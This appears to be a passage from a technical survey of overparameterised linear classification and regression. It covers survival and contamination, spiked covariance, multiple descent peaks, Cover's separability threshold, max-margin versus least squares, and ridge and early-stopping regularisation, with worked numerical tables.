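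### Why a shrunken signal can still classify

Classification can also succeed when the first condition, on $r_0$, fails. Muthukumar and colleagues compare the two tasks on Gaussian features, with a target that depends on a single strong feature. For regression the labels are the values of that feature, and for classification they are its signs. Two numbers describe the fit. Survival, SU, is the fraction of the true weight that remains after fitting. Contamination, CN, is the standard deviation of everything that the other features add to the score. The errors are

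$$\text{squared test error}=(1-\mathrm{SU})^2+\mathrm{CN}^2,\qquad \text{test error}=\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\mathrm{CN}}{\mathrm{SU}} .$$

Regression needs SU close to 1 and CN close to 0. Classification only needs CN to be small compared with SU, because shrinking a score does not change its sign.

Suppose n = 1,000, the strong feature has variance 1, and a million weak features have variance 0.01 each. Then ω is about 10 and survival is 1/(1 + ω), or 9%. The regression's squared test error is 0.83, not much better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The classifier trained on signs is wrong about 12% of the time. If we split the same total variance among 100 million weak features, the regression error remains 0.83, but the classification error drops to about 1.3%. The extra features don't change survival, because ω depends on their total variance, but they reduce contamination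 by spreading the noise more thinly.

Muthukumar and colleagues turn this into a theorem with three regimes. They let d = n^p with p > 1, give $n^r$ features the variance $n^{p-q-r}$, and give the rest a variance close to 1. A larger q makes the strong features less distinct. As n grows:

- If q < 1 − r, both errors tend to zero.
- If q lies between 1 − r and 1 − r + (p − 1)/2, the squared error tends to 1, as if the fit had learned nothing, while the classification error tends to zero.
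- If q is larger still, the classification error tends to one half as well.

Both boundaries follow from the fixed-point equation. Since ω is about $n^{p-1}$, the ratio of ω to the strong variance is $n^{q+r-1}$, and the signal survives only if q + r < 1. The ratio CN/SU is $n^{q+r-1}$ times roughly $\sqrt{n/d} = n^{-(p-1)/2}$, so the extra features let classification succeed up to q + r < 1 + (p − 1)/2.

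Training on signs instead of real values multiplies the signal by a further factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, and flipped labels multiply it by 1 − 2ε, as they do for the Gaussian clouds. Neither factor changes the sign of the score, so the three regimes remain the same. The theorem assumes that the features are independent Gaussians after rotation and that the target lies entirely in the strong directions.

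### Does it help if the signal lies along the strongest direction?

In the table with two eigenvalues, putting the signal in the strong directions reduced the error, but that comparison held the amount of signal fixed. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) instead fixes the true weight vector β and changes the variance of the data. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, which has variance 1 + γ, and the labels are $x\cdot\beta$ plus noise. The paper covers only regression in the proportional limit and assumes noise with no preferred direction.

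If β has length 1 and points along the spike, their exact formula for α < 1 simplifies to

$$(1-\alpha)\frac{1+\gamma}{(1+\alpha\gamma)^2}+\sigma^2\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If β is perpendicular to the spike, the fraction is replaced by 1. Alignment therefore helps only if γ > (1 − 2α)/α². With more than half as many samples as weights, alignment always helps. With α = 0.1, it helps only if γ is above 80. At that ratio, the spike appears as a separate eigenvalue of the sample covariance once γ exceeds $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, about 3.2, so alignment can hurt even when the spike is plainly visible in the data.

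With a stronger spike, the fit recovers a larger fraction of the signal, but the labels also vary more because $x\cdot\beta$ has variance 1 + γ. With α = 0.1 and no label noise, the aligned squared error is 0.9 without a spike, rises to 2.5 at γ = 8 and falls to 0.09 at γ = 1,000. As a fraction of the label variance, the error always decreases as γ grows.

These two effects also determine the type of overfitting when the number of weights per sample, 1/α, grows without limit:

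| Strength of the spike | β along the spike | β perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|
| γ stays constant | Tempered | Tempered |
| γ grows, but more slowly than 1/α² | Catastrophic | Tempered |
| γ grows in proportion to 1/α² | Tempered | Tempered |
| γ grows faster than 1/α² | Benign | Tempered |

Li and Sonthalia also study labels that depend on the spike and on the remaining noise with different coefficients, so that no linear function of the input fits them exactly. Overfitting is then never benign when the test and training data come from the same source. For the strongest spikes they consider, with a variance proportional to d, alignment helps only if the ratio of the two coefficients lies between α and 2 − α. In their experiments, alignment could also harm nonlinear models.

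The growth of the labels does not matter for a classifier that fits the same noiseless labels and keeps only the sign of the score. The ratio of contamination to survival is $\frac{\omega}{1+\gamma}\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, which always decreases as the spike grows. At α = 0.1, going from no spike to γ = 8 lowers the share of wrong signs from 40% to 10%, even though it nearly triples the squared error. In this model, alignment therefore harms only the squared error.

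### More than one peak

Unequal variances can also create extra peaks in the learning curve. Suppose 100 directions have variance 1 and 900 have variance 0.0001. The test error from fitting noise, as a multiple of σ², is about 1 at 50 samples, 16 at 100 samples and 0.9 at 300 samples, before it diverges at 1,000. At 100 samples, there are as many samples as strong directions, so the problem is almost square. The peak stays finite because the model can use the weak directions to fit part of the labels, which has the effect of a small penalty.

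An infinite peak can occur away from α = 1 only if some variances are exactly zero. In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give each training example its own covariance matrix and allow some examples to have zero variance in some directions. In the simplest case, only a fraction θ of the features ever vary, and the peak moves to α = θ.

Two separate groups of examples produce two peaks. Suppose half of the examples vary only in the first 200 of 1,000 features, and the other half only in the remaining 800. The first group has as many examples as active features when n = 400, and the second when n = 1,600, so the peaks are at α = 0.4 and α = 1.6. There is no peak at n = 1,000, where the noise adds a moderate 1.2σ² to the error.

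When the groups overlap, the peaks are harder to locate by eye. Huang and colleagues draw a graph that links each example to the directions in which it varies, then find a maximum matching, which pairs as many examples with directions as possible. The fit can miss the signal in any direction that some maximum matching leaves unpaired, and the error diverges when the remaining pairing leaves no freedom. If every covariance is positive definite and all of them share the same eigenvectors, the error diverges only at α = 1, however much their eigenvalues differ. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this also holds without shared eigenvectors.

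Zeros of this kind occur in practice. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each training example, makes the rows of X dependent, and the theory treats this as another zero pattern. In an experiment with five copies of each of 100 examples, the copies produced peaks that the original data did not have. Pooling real gene expression data with samples from a generative network, which vary in fewer directions, produced two peaks. An earlier paper, *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023), reports a peak above α = 1 in data where some examples lie on a single line. Those examples barely affect the smallest eigenvalue, so the peak occurs where the number of other examples equals the number of features.

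All of these results on multiple peaks are for regression. Huang and colleagues assume Gaussian data, shared eigenvectors and a penalty that shrinks slowly to zero, rather than an exact ridgeless fit. The divergence comes from small singular values of X, which do not depend on the labels, so a least-squares classifier trained on such data should have peaks in the same places.

### Contaminated training data

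In the models above, noise affects every label in the same way. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) simulates a harsher case in which some training examples are grossly wrong. The task is regression with 50 training examples and 20 useful features, which are either independent or equally correlated. In 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples, Werner added 100 to either the label or a tenth of the input entries, then measured the error on clean test data.

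Werner compared the minimum-norm interpolator with robust boosting, a trimmed method that drops the worst-fitting examples, and regressions that use the Huber and Tukey losses, which limit the influence of large errors. With enough features, the interpolator's error descended a second time and was lower than that of the robust methods, even though a single corrupted label can move ordinary least squares arbitrarily far.

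For independent features, the second descent mostly reflects predictions shrinking towards zero. Suppose 10% of the labels are corrupted and the true weights are standard normal, so the signal has a variance of about 20. The corruption acts like label noise with a mean square of 1,000. Under the formula for independent features, the expected squared error falls from about 1,030 with 100 features to about 37 with 3,000, because the extra features dilute the corruption. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 20, so a lower error than the robust methods does not imply that the interpolator has learned the signal. Correlated features can do better, provided that the signal lies in the strong directions.

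## Does the peak depend on using the square loss?

The peak at n = d comes from fitting scores to the exact values +1 and −1. Logistic regression, the most common alternative, has no target values. For an example with label y and score w·x, its loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-t}),\qquad t = y\,w\cdot x .$$

The logistic loss on an example shrinks towards zero as its score grows in the direction of its label, but never reaches zero. An example with label +1 and score 3 has a logistic loss of 0.05 and a square loss of 4. If some weight vector w puts every training example on its correct side, scaling up w drives the logistic training loss towards zero. If no such w exists, the loss has a finite minimiser. The threshold for logistic regression is therefore the separability threshold, the largest sample ratio at which a hyperplane can separate the two classes.

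### How many examples can a hyperplane separate?

Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 for labels that carry no information. Let C(n, d) be the number of ways to label n points in d dimensions so that some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes. The points can lie anywhere, as long as any d of them are linearly independent.

Now add a point. Every separable labelling of the old points still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels only if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, and the hyperplanes through that point behave like hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions. So C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), which gives

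$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Dividing by the $2^n$ possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable. This equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses, which is exactly one half at n = 2d. With d = 1,000, the probability is 99% for 1,900 examples and 1.5% for 2,100. In the proportional limit, it drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at α = 2.

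Informative labels are easier to separate, so their threshold is higher. For two Gaussian clouds with signal strength s, the result of Deng and colleagues, written in terms of α, is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^*} = \min_{0\le u<1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[(G-us)_+^2\big]}{1-u^2},$$

where G is a standard normal variable, the subscript + replaces negative values by zero, and u is the cosine of the angle between w and the signal. At s = 0 the minimum is 1/2, which is Cover's value. The threshold α\* is about 2.3 for s = 0.5, 3.7 for s = 1 and 21 for s = 2. With s = 2, 1,000 weights and 20,000 examples, the best possible rule misclassifies about 455 of the training examples, yet some other hyperplane gets all 20,000 right.

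*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that the change is equally sharp for Gaussian inputs with logistic labels, and that its position depends on the size of the true coefficients. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) reports that correlation between features does not move it if the overall signal strength stays the same. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical input distributions and to many other binary-label models.

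### The max-margin classifier

Below the separability threshold many hyperplanes separate the data, and gradient descent on the logistic loss picks one of them. Each example pulls on the weights with strength $1/(1+e^{t})$, which is close to $e^{-t}$ once t is large. An example at t = 10 then pulls about seven times as hard as one at t = 12. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest t decide where w points. The length of w increases without limit, but its direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine:

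$$\min_w \|w\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The support vectors are the examples with $y_i\,w\cdot x_i = 1$. They are the closest to the decision boundary, at distance 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

The minimum-norm interpolator solves the same problem, except that each label times its score must equal 1 instead of being at least 1. Every interpolator meets the looser constraints, so the max-margin weights are never longer than the interpolating ones. Take the three points in the plane from the first section, (2, 1) and (1, −1) with label +1 and (1, 2) with label −1. No weight vector fits all three labels exactly. The max-margin weights are (1, −1), which give the three points scores of 1, 2 and −1. Least squares counts the second point's score of 2 as an error, so it has to compromise between the three labels.

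### A kink instead of a blow-up

Deng and colleagues give the error of the max-margin classifier in the proportional limit through a minimisation over two numbers. For Gaussian clouds with fixed s, this reduces to one equation for a cutoff c:

$$\mathbb E\big[(c-G)_+^2\big] + \alpha s^2 k^2 = \frac1\alpha,\qquad k=\mathbb E\big[(c-G)_+\big].$$

The test error is then $Q(\alpha s^2 k)$, and the share of training examples that are support vectors is the probability that G is below c. The table uses s = 2, like the earlier least-squares table.

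| Sample ratio α | Least-squares error | Max-margin error | Share of support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.082 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.062 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 18% |
| 20.7 (threshold) | 0.026 | 0.048 | 5% |

The max-margin classifier's error does not peak at α = 1 and falls from each row to the next. At n = d, about half of the examples score above 1, and because scores are allowed to exceed 1, the classifier does not need huge weights. This fits Duin's experiments, in which the error of a support vector machine fell steadily as samples were added.

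The logistic fit does become singular at its own threshold, because the margin shrinks to zero and the length of w diverges. But the direction of w stays good. There are at least twice as many examples as weights there, and the last hyperplane that still separates the classes keeps a definite angle to the signal, with u about 0.83 in this example. The sign of a score does not depend on the length of w, so the error stays far below one half.

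A peak can still appear when the horizontal axis is the number of features. Deng and colleagues plotted such curves for both data models. For logistic labels they used the polynomial rule, in which later features carry less signal, with exponent γ = 2 and total signal r of 5, 10 and 25. They checked the theory with gradient descent on problems with 150 weights, averaged over 500 runs. For Gaussian clouds they simulated 200 examples with up to 600 features. In every plot the error falls, rises until the data become separable, and falls again. When all features are equally useful, the lowest error comes after that point at every signal strength they plotted, but it comes before that point when the signal fades quickly across features (γ = 5).

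The margin does not predict these curves. In one plot, the error on the separable side falls and then rises, while the normalised margin, which classical error bounds use, changes in only one direction.

The kink occurs in the same place when there are more than two classes. Loureiro and colleagues trained classifiers on several Gaussian clusters with the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. They found that the error curve has its cusp exactly where the clusters stop being separable.

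### The two losses on the same data

To compare the two losses, Kini and Thrampoulidis plotted the theoretical error against the number of features per example. They made one plot for logistic labels and one for Gaussian clouds, both using the polynomial rule with three values of γ. They do not give the total signal for either plot in the text.

The square-loss cusp is at d = n in every case, while the position of the logistic kink depends on the data but is always below d = n/2. The logistic error also changes much less as features are added, even close to the kink. Before the data become separable, the two losses give almost indistinguishable errors in the plots, and once d exceeds n, the logistic loss always gives the lower error.

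Someone who can choose the number of features cares about the lowest point of each curve. For logistic labels, the logistic loss has the lower minimum at γ = 2, but the square loss does at γ = 5. At γ = 5, a classifier with one feature for every five examples already has 60% of the squared signal, compared with 31% at γ = 2. Small classifiers therefore do well at γ = 5, and they are far from the square loss's peak.

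The near-tie on non-separable data also depends on the signal. For Gaussian clouds with s = 1 and a sample ratio just above 3.7, the logistic solution has only just become finite, and its error is about 0.27, compared with 0.22 for least squares.

### When the square loss is the best choice

That gap follows from a general theorem. In *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, Mai and Liao (2019) proved that the square loss has the lowest classification error of all smooth convex losses for two balanced classes centred at ±μ with any shared covariance matrix. This is surprising because the logistic model describes the class probabilities of such data exactly, and logistic regression is the maximum-likelihood method for them.

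The proof for the case without a penalty is short. Write $a_i = y_ix_i$ and let $c_i = -\ell'(w\cdot a_i)$ be the pull of example i, where ℓ is the loss. At the minimum the pulls cancel, so $\sum_i c_ia_i = 0$. This confines the vector c to a space of n − d dimensions that depends only on the data, whatever the loss. Mai and Liao show that every unpenalised solution points along the ideal direction on average, and that its error is approximately

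$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d\,\|c\|^2/(\sum_i c_i)^2}}\right),$$

where s again measures the distance between the classes in units of the noise. The fraction $\|c\|/\sum_i c_i$ depends only on the angle between c and the vector of ones, and a smaller angle means a lower error.

For the square loss, $c_i$ is proportional to the residual $1 - w\cdot a_i$, and $c$ is the projection of the vector of ones onto the space that contains $c$. No other vector in that space makes a smaller angle with the vector of ones, so no other loss can do better. Substituting the training loss from the derivation for two clouds, $\|c\|^2 = \sum_i c_i = n(1-1/\alpha)/(1+s^2)$, recovers the closed form for $\alpha > 1$. Mai and Liao also prove that no weighted average of the solutions of several losses can beat least squares alone.

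The theorem compares only losses whose unpenalised solution exists and is finite, so it does not contradict the table, where the max-margin classifier beats least squares at α = 2. At s = 2 and α = 2 the data are separable, so the logistic loss has no finite solution and the theorem does not cover it. For these clouds the max-margin classifier has the lower error up to α ≈ 3. Least squares has the lower error from there to the threshold at α = 21, and the theorem guarantees that this continues above the threshold.

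Another theorem covers every sample ratio, including d > n, but it assumes that each loss uses its own best ridge penalty. The ridgeless interpolator has no penalty, so the theorem does not rule out a lower error for the max-margin classifier. For clouds with equal variance in all directions, the best penalty is infinitely strong, which turns least squares into the nearest mean rule. At α = 0.5 and s = 2, that rule has an error of 0.051, lower than both entries in the table.

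The data model matters too. Mai and Liao extend their theorems to non-Gaussian noise, provided that the signal is spread over many directions of the covariance matrix, but not to data in which the label is generated from the input. For such data, *Sharp Asymptotics and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary Models* (2020) designs losses that provably outperform existing ones, including the square loss. With logistic labels the improvement over least squares is small, which explains why Kini and Thrampoulidis saw almost no difference between the two losses on non-separable data.

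### When every example is a support vector

In the first row of the table, the two classifiers have the same error to three decimals, and 99% of the examples are support vectors. If every example is a support vector, every inequality in the max-margin problem holds as an equality, so its solution is the minimum-norm interpolator. Logistic regression and ridgeless least squares then give the same classifier. Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed this in plots of the two methods on one-dimensional data with Fourier features.

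The max-margin classifier coincides with the minimum-norm interpolator, with every example a support vector, exactly when all n examples pass a leave-one-out test. Example i passes if the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to the other examples gives $x_i$ a score that is below 1 when multiplied by $y_i$. This condition arises because the interpolator for all n examples is a sum of the vectors $y_ix_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the coefficient of example i is positive exactly when that example passes. The max-margin classifier is a sum of the same kind, but its coefficients cannot be negative.

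Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the labels are unrelated to them. When d is much larger than n, the input vectors are nearly perpendicular and the interpolator has squared length close to n/d. The left-out score is then a normal variable with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/d}$. The largest of n such variables is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above zero, so all of them stay below 1 if

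$$d > 2n\log n .$$

*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that this threshold is exact for large n. With 500 examples, the threshold is about 6,200 features. The paper also simulates six input distributions, with 400 trials for each combination of n and d, and the transition appears in the same place for all six.

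An earlier paper, *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020), had shown that d of order n log n is enough for the solutions to coincide and, for Gaussian inputs, that d of order n is not. Ardeshir and colleagues then showed that order n log n is necessary. In the proportional limit the solutions therefore never coincide exactly, because log n eventually exceeds any fixed ratio d/n. The difference hardly affects test error once α is as low as 0.1.

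When features have unequal variances, effective dimensions replace d. The solutions coincide if the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance ($r_0$ in the theory of benign overfitting) exceeds a constant times n log n. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to kernel methods and more general models of the labels.

Classical guarantees for support vector machines rely on there being few support vectors, so they give no useful bound when every example is a support vector. The formulas for minimum-norm interpolation apply in that case, and Muthukumar and colleagues used them to prove that the max-margin classifier can still have a test error close to zero.

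### Changing the norm

When several solutions fit the training data perfectly under a given loss, the norm determines which one training selects. Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, kept the square loss but minimised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. They studied regression with Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector that is mostly zeros. The error still peaks at n = d and then falls as features are added. If few enough of the true weights are nonzero, it later rises and falls again, whereas the ordinary minimum-norm fit in their plots has a single descent beyond n = d. In this model, changing the norm changes the curve beyond the peak but does not move the peak.

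### Recent evidence from neural networks

Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, asked what happens with losses that are further from the square loss. Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, using records in which some patients leave the study before the event happens. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of neural survival model on synthetic data and increased their size. In all four the training loss approached its lowest possible value, but the test loss behaved differently:

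| Model | Treatment of time | Test loss beyond the interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | Continuous | Clear second descent that levels off above the earlier minimum |
| DeepSurv | Continuous | Weak second descent |
| Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR | Discrete | Brief dip, then a sustained rise |

They attribute the differences to finite-norm interpolation, which means that the loss can reach its minimum with weights of bounded size. This is possible with the square loss but not with the logistic loss. They misreport one earlier result, describing the logistic peak in Kini and Thrampoulidis's paper as sharper than the square-loss peak, when that paper reports a milder one.

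Their curves also show test loss, which can behave very differently from classification error. If gradient descent on the logistic loss runs to convergence on separable data, the weights grow without limit, and so does the loss on any misclassified test example. The test loss is then infinite over the whole separable range, even where the classification error is 5%. A curve of logistic test loss from a fully trained linear model therefore has no second descent, although the model's error curve can have one.

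Deep networks trained with cross-entropy do show double descent in practice, where training stops after finitely many steps. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots the test cross-entropy of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 images as its layers get wider, and the curve shows double descent.

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trains convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-10, with some or all of the training labels replaced by random ones. With 20% label noise, the test cross-entropy and classification error of single networks both peak near the interpolation threshold. Averaging the predicted probabilities of eight networks, sampled by gradient descent with added noise, removes the peak in cross-entropy and shrinks the one in classification error. The peak in single networks therefore comes largely from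 variation between fits to the same noisy data, as it does for least squares near n = d.

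## Does regularisation remove the peak?

A strong enough ridge penalty removes the peak in every linear model whose error we can calculate. For two balanced Gaussian clouds, a stronger penalty gives a lower test error at every sample ratio.

### The ridge formula

Along the singular direction $v_k$, ridge regression multiplies the label noise by $\sigma_k/(\sigma_k^2+n\lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma_k$. The squared length of the noise part was proportional to the sum of $1/\sigma_k^2$, which diverges at α = 1. It is now proportional to

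$$\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{(\sigma_k^2+n\lambda)^2} .$$

No term exceeds $1/(4n\lambda)$ and there are at most n of them, so the sum is at most $1/(4\lambda)$ at any sample ratio.

Its exact value comes from the distribution of the singular values. Let B again hold the noise perpendicular to the signal, one row per example. In the proportional limit, the nonzero eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix $BB^\top/n$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a fixed density

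$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(x_+-x)(x-x_-)}}{2\pi x},\qquad x_\pm=\left(1\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha}\right)^2 ,$$

between $x_-$ and $x_+$. For α > 1, a share 1 − 1/α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The Stieltjes transform of this distribution at −λ is the average of $1/(x+\lambda)$ over all the eigenvalues. Call it 1/ω. The trace argument used for correlated features, with nλ added to the matrix, gives

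$$\omega = \lambda+\frac{\omega}{\alpha(1+\omega)},\qquad \omega=\frac{b+\sqrt{b^2+4\alpha^2\lambda}}{2\alpha},\quad b=1+\alpha\lambda-\alpha .$$

With λ = 0 and α < 1, this is the earlier value (1 − α)/α.

The rest follows the ridgeless derivation. For a given signal part m, the best orthogonal part v leaves a training objective of $\lambda T(m)/\omega$, where $T(m)=(1-ms)^2+m^2$. The penalty on m adds $\lambda m^2$, so ridge regression minimises $\omega m^2+T(m)$, and

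$$m=\frac{s}{1+s^2+\omega},\qquad \|v\|^2=\frac{T(m)}{\alpha(1+\omega)^2-1} .$$

The second expression uses the derivative of the Stieltjes transform with respect to λ. Substituting both into $Q(s/\sqrt{1+\rho^2})$ gives a single formula for both sides of the threshold:

$$\text{test error}=Q\!\left(s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-D}{1+1/(\alpha s^2)}}\right),\qquad D=\frac{1}{\alpha(1+\omega)^2} .$$

The fixed-point equations of Mignacco and colleagues for the square loss reduce to the same expression. Without a penalty, D is 1/α above the threshold and α below it, which recovers the closed form. At α = 1, D is therefore 1 and the error is one half. Any positive λ makes ω positive and D smaller than 1. The table shows the test error for s = 2.

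| Sample ratio α | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

At λ = 0.1 only a slight bump remains below the threshold, and at λ = 1 the error falls from each row to the next.

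### An infinitely strong penalty averages the data

As λ grows, the term nλ swamps $X^\top X$ in the ridge solution, which approaches

$$w_\lambda\approx\frac1\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i .$$

The weights shrink to zero, but their direction approaches the average of the $y_ix_i$, which gives the nearest mean classifier. $D$ goes to zero, and the error approaches the value given earlier for that classifier, $Q\big(s/\sqrt{1+1/(\alpha s^2)}\big)$.

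Mignacco and colleagues prove that no method can do better on balanced clouds without prior knowledge of μ. If every direction of μ is equally likely beforehand, the average of the $y_ix_i$ contains all the training set's information about μ, so the best guess for a new input is the sign of its inner product with that average. They also show that the choice of loss hardly matters at this extreme. When the weights are tiny, a smooth loss is nearly linear over the range of the scores, so training with the logistic loss also yields the average. In their plots, the kinks of the logistic and hinge losses fade as the penalty grows, as does the peak of the square loss.

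With s = 2 and α = 1, squared test error is lowest, at 0.288, for λ ≈ 0.8, where the classification error is 0.052. As λ grows to infinity, every score shrinks to zero and the squared error rises to 1, but the classification error falls to 0.037. Tuning λ on the validation squared loss therefore gives too small a penalty for classification.

### Unequal classes need a finite penalty

An infinite penalty is ruinous if the classes differ in size and the classifier has an unpenalised intercept. In the notation of the unequal-class formula, with a share π of positives and a distance Δ between the means, the boundary is at

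$$\theta=\frac\Delta2+\frac{(1-2\pi)(1+\omega)}{2\pi(1-\pi)\Delta} .$$

As ω grows, the weights vanish and the intercept tends to 2π − 1. The decision boundary moves indefinitely far from the larger class, and in the limit the classifier assigns every input to that class.

For π = 0.2, Δ = 2 and α = 2, the error is 0.219 without a penalty and 0.2 with an infinite one. The best ridge penalty, λ ≈ 0.56, gives 0.162. Mignacco and colleagues find the same pattern across sample ratios, and the tuned classifier never quite reaches the optimum. The averaging rule already has the optimal direction, so it reaches the optimum, an error of 0.141 in this example, if one sets its intercept separately.

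An infinite penalty is optimal when the classes are exactly balanced, but a finite training set rarely contains the same number of each, even if both are equally likely. The intercept then reflects the difference. In simulations with 10,000 dimensions and equally likely classes, the error still rose to one half at very large λ. A large but finite penalty avoids this, as does leaving out the intercept when the clouds are known to be symmetric about the origin.

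### Does a tuned error always fall with more data?

For regression, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that it does when the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Write β for the true weights and τ for the standard deviation of the label noise. The best total penalty nλ is $d\tau^2/\|\beta\|^2$, whatever the number of samples, and the expected error beyond the unavoidable $\tau^2$ is then

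$$\mathbb E\sum_{k=1}^d\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_k^2+d\tau^2/\|\beta\|^2},$$

where the sum includes directions with $\sigma_k=0$. Adding a row to a matrix never lowers any of its singular values, so every term stays the same or shrinks. The theorem holds for every n and d, with no appeal to a limit, and for every β. It also holds for any fixed total penalty larger than the best one, so erring on the strong side does not bring the peak back.

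In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, a signal of length 1 and τ = 0.1, the best total penalty is 10. The largest squared singular value at n = 1,000 is about 4,000, and only about 64 of the 1,000 are below 10. Damping mainly these few directions is enough:

| Samples n | Error without penalty | Error with best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.095 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.059 |

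Nakkiran and colleagues prove a matching result for model size, using a model fitted to a random d-dimensional projection of the inputs. With the best penalty for each d, increasing d never makes the model worse.

Tuning the ridge penalty λ does not guarantee that test error falls with sample size for all data. One counterexample uses a model with two weights. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The first weight needs almost no penalty and the second, which is fitted to noise, needs a strong one, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. With the best λ for each sample size, the expected squared error is below 8.157 with one sample and above 8.179 with two. The rise is tiny, and it depends on noise that varies with the input.

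For correlated Gaussian inputs with uniform noise, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2020) conjectures that the test error of ridge regression with an optimally tuned penalty still falls with every added sample. The paper reports numerical checks of a sufficient condition in many instances. In one simulation with 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, the unpenalised error peaks near 15 and 30 samples, and the tuned error has neither peak. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) proves the claim in the limit where samples and features grow in proportion, for true weights that have no preferred direction.

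### Stopping early

Gradient descent applies a penalty of its own if it stops before it converges. Gradient flow on the square loss, started from zero and run for a time t, gives

$$w_t=\sum_k\frac{1-e^{-\sigma_k^2t}}{\sigma_k}\,(u_k\cdot y)\,v_k .$$

Ridge regression replaces the gradient flow factor $1-e^{-\sigma_k^2t}$ with $\sigma_k^2/(\sigma_k^2+n\lambda)$. If $n\lambda = 1/t$, both factors are close to 1 for large singular values and close to $\sigma_k^2t$ for small ones. Because of this resemblance, Misiakiewicz and Montanari study ridge regression as a substitute for the path of gradient flow.

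Gradient descent started from zero takes a first step proportional to $X^\top y$, the label-weighted sum of the inputs. This step therefore gives the averaging classifier, and on balanced clouds no later step can lower the error in the proportional limit.

Regression needs longer training. *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model* (Bodin and Macris, 2022) derives the squared test error at every moment of training, for Gaussian features with a general covariance. The formula is a set of integrals over the spectrum of the data matrix, weighted by factors like those above, and it converges to the ridge or ridgeless error as training time goes to infinity. For some covariances, the error descends several times during training. The predictions also matched the learning curves of gradient descent on MNIST.

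For features with equal variance, we can carry out the calculation with the Marchenko–Pastur density. Take n = d = 1,000 and τ = 0.1 again, with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$:

| Gradient steps | Error beyond the label noise |
|---|---|
| 240 | 0.098 |
| 2,400 | 0.17 |
| 24,000 | 0.51 |
| 240,000 | 1.6 |

The error reaches its minimum near 240 steps, where it is almost as low as the tuned ridge error of 0.095. After that, the noise part grows only as the square root of the training time. The smallest squared singular value is about 0.001, against 4,000 for the largest, so gradient descent needs millions of steps to converge. Few experiments run that long, which is one reason measured peaks are lower than the theory of the ridgeless limit predicts.

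### When zero or less is the best penalty

The best penalty can also be smaller than expected, because features with little variance already act as a penalty. With feature variances $\ell_j$, the equation for ω becomes

$$\omega=\lambda+\frac1n\sum_j\frac{\ell_j\,\omega}{\ell_j+\omega} .$$

The fit depends on λ only through ω, and for d > n the sum keeps ω positive even at λ = 0. If that built-in penalty is already too strong, a negative λ reduces it. The solution still exists as long as −λ is less than the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top/n$.

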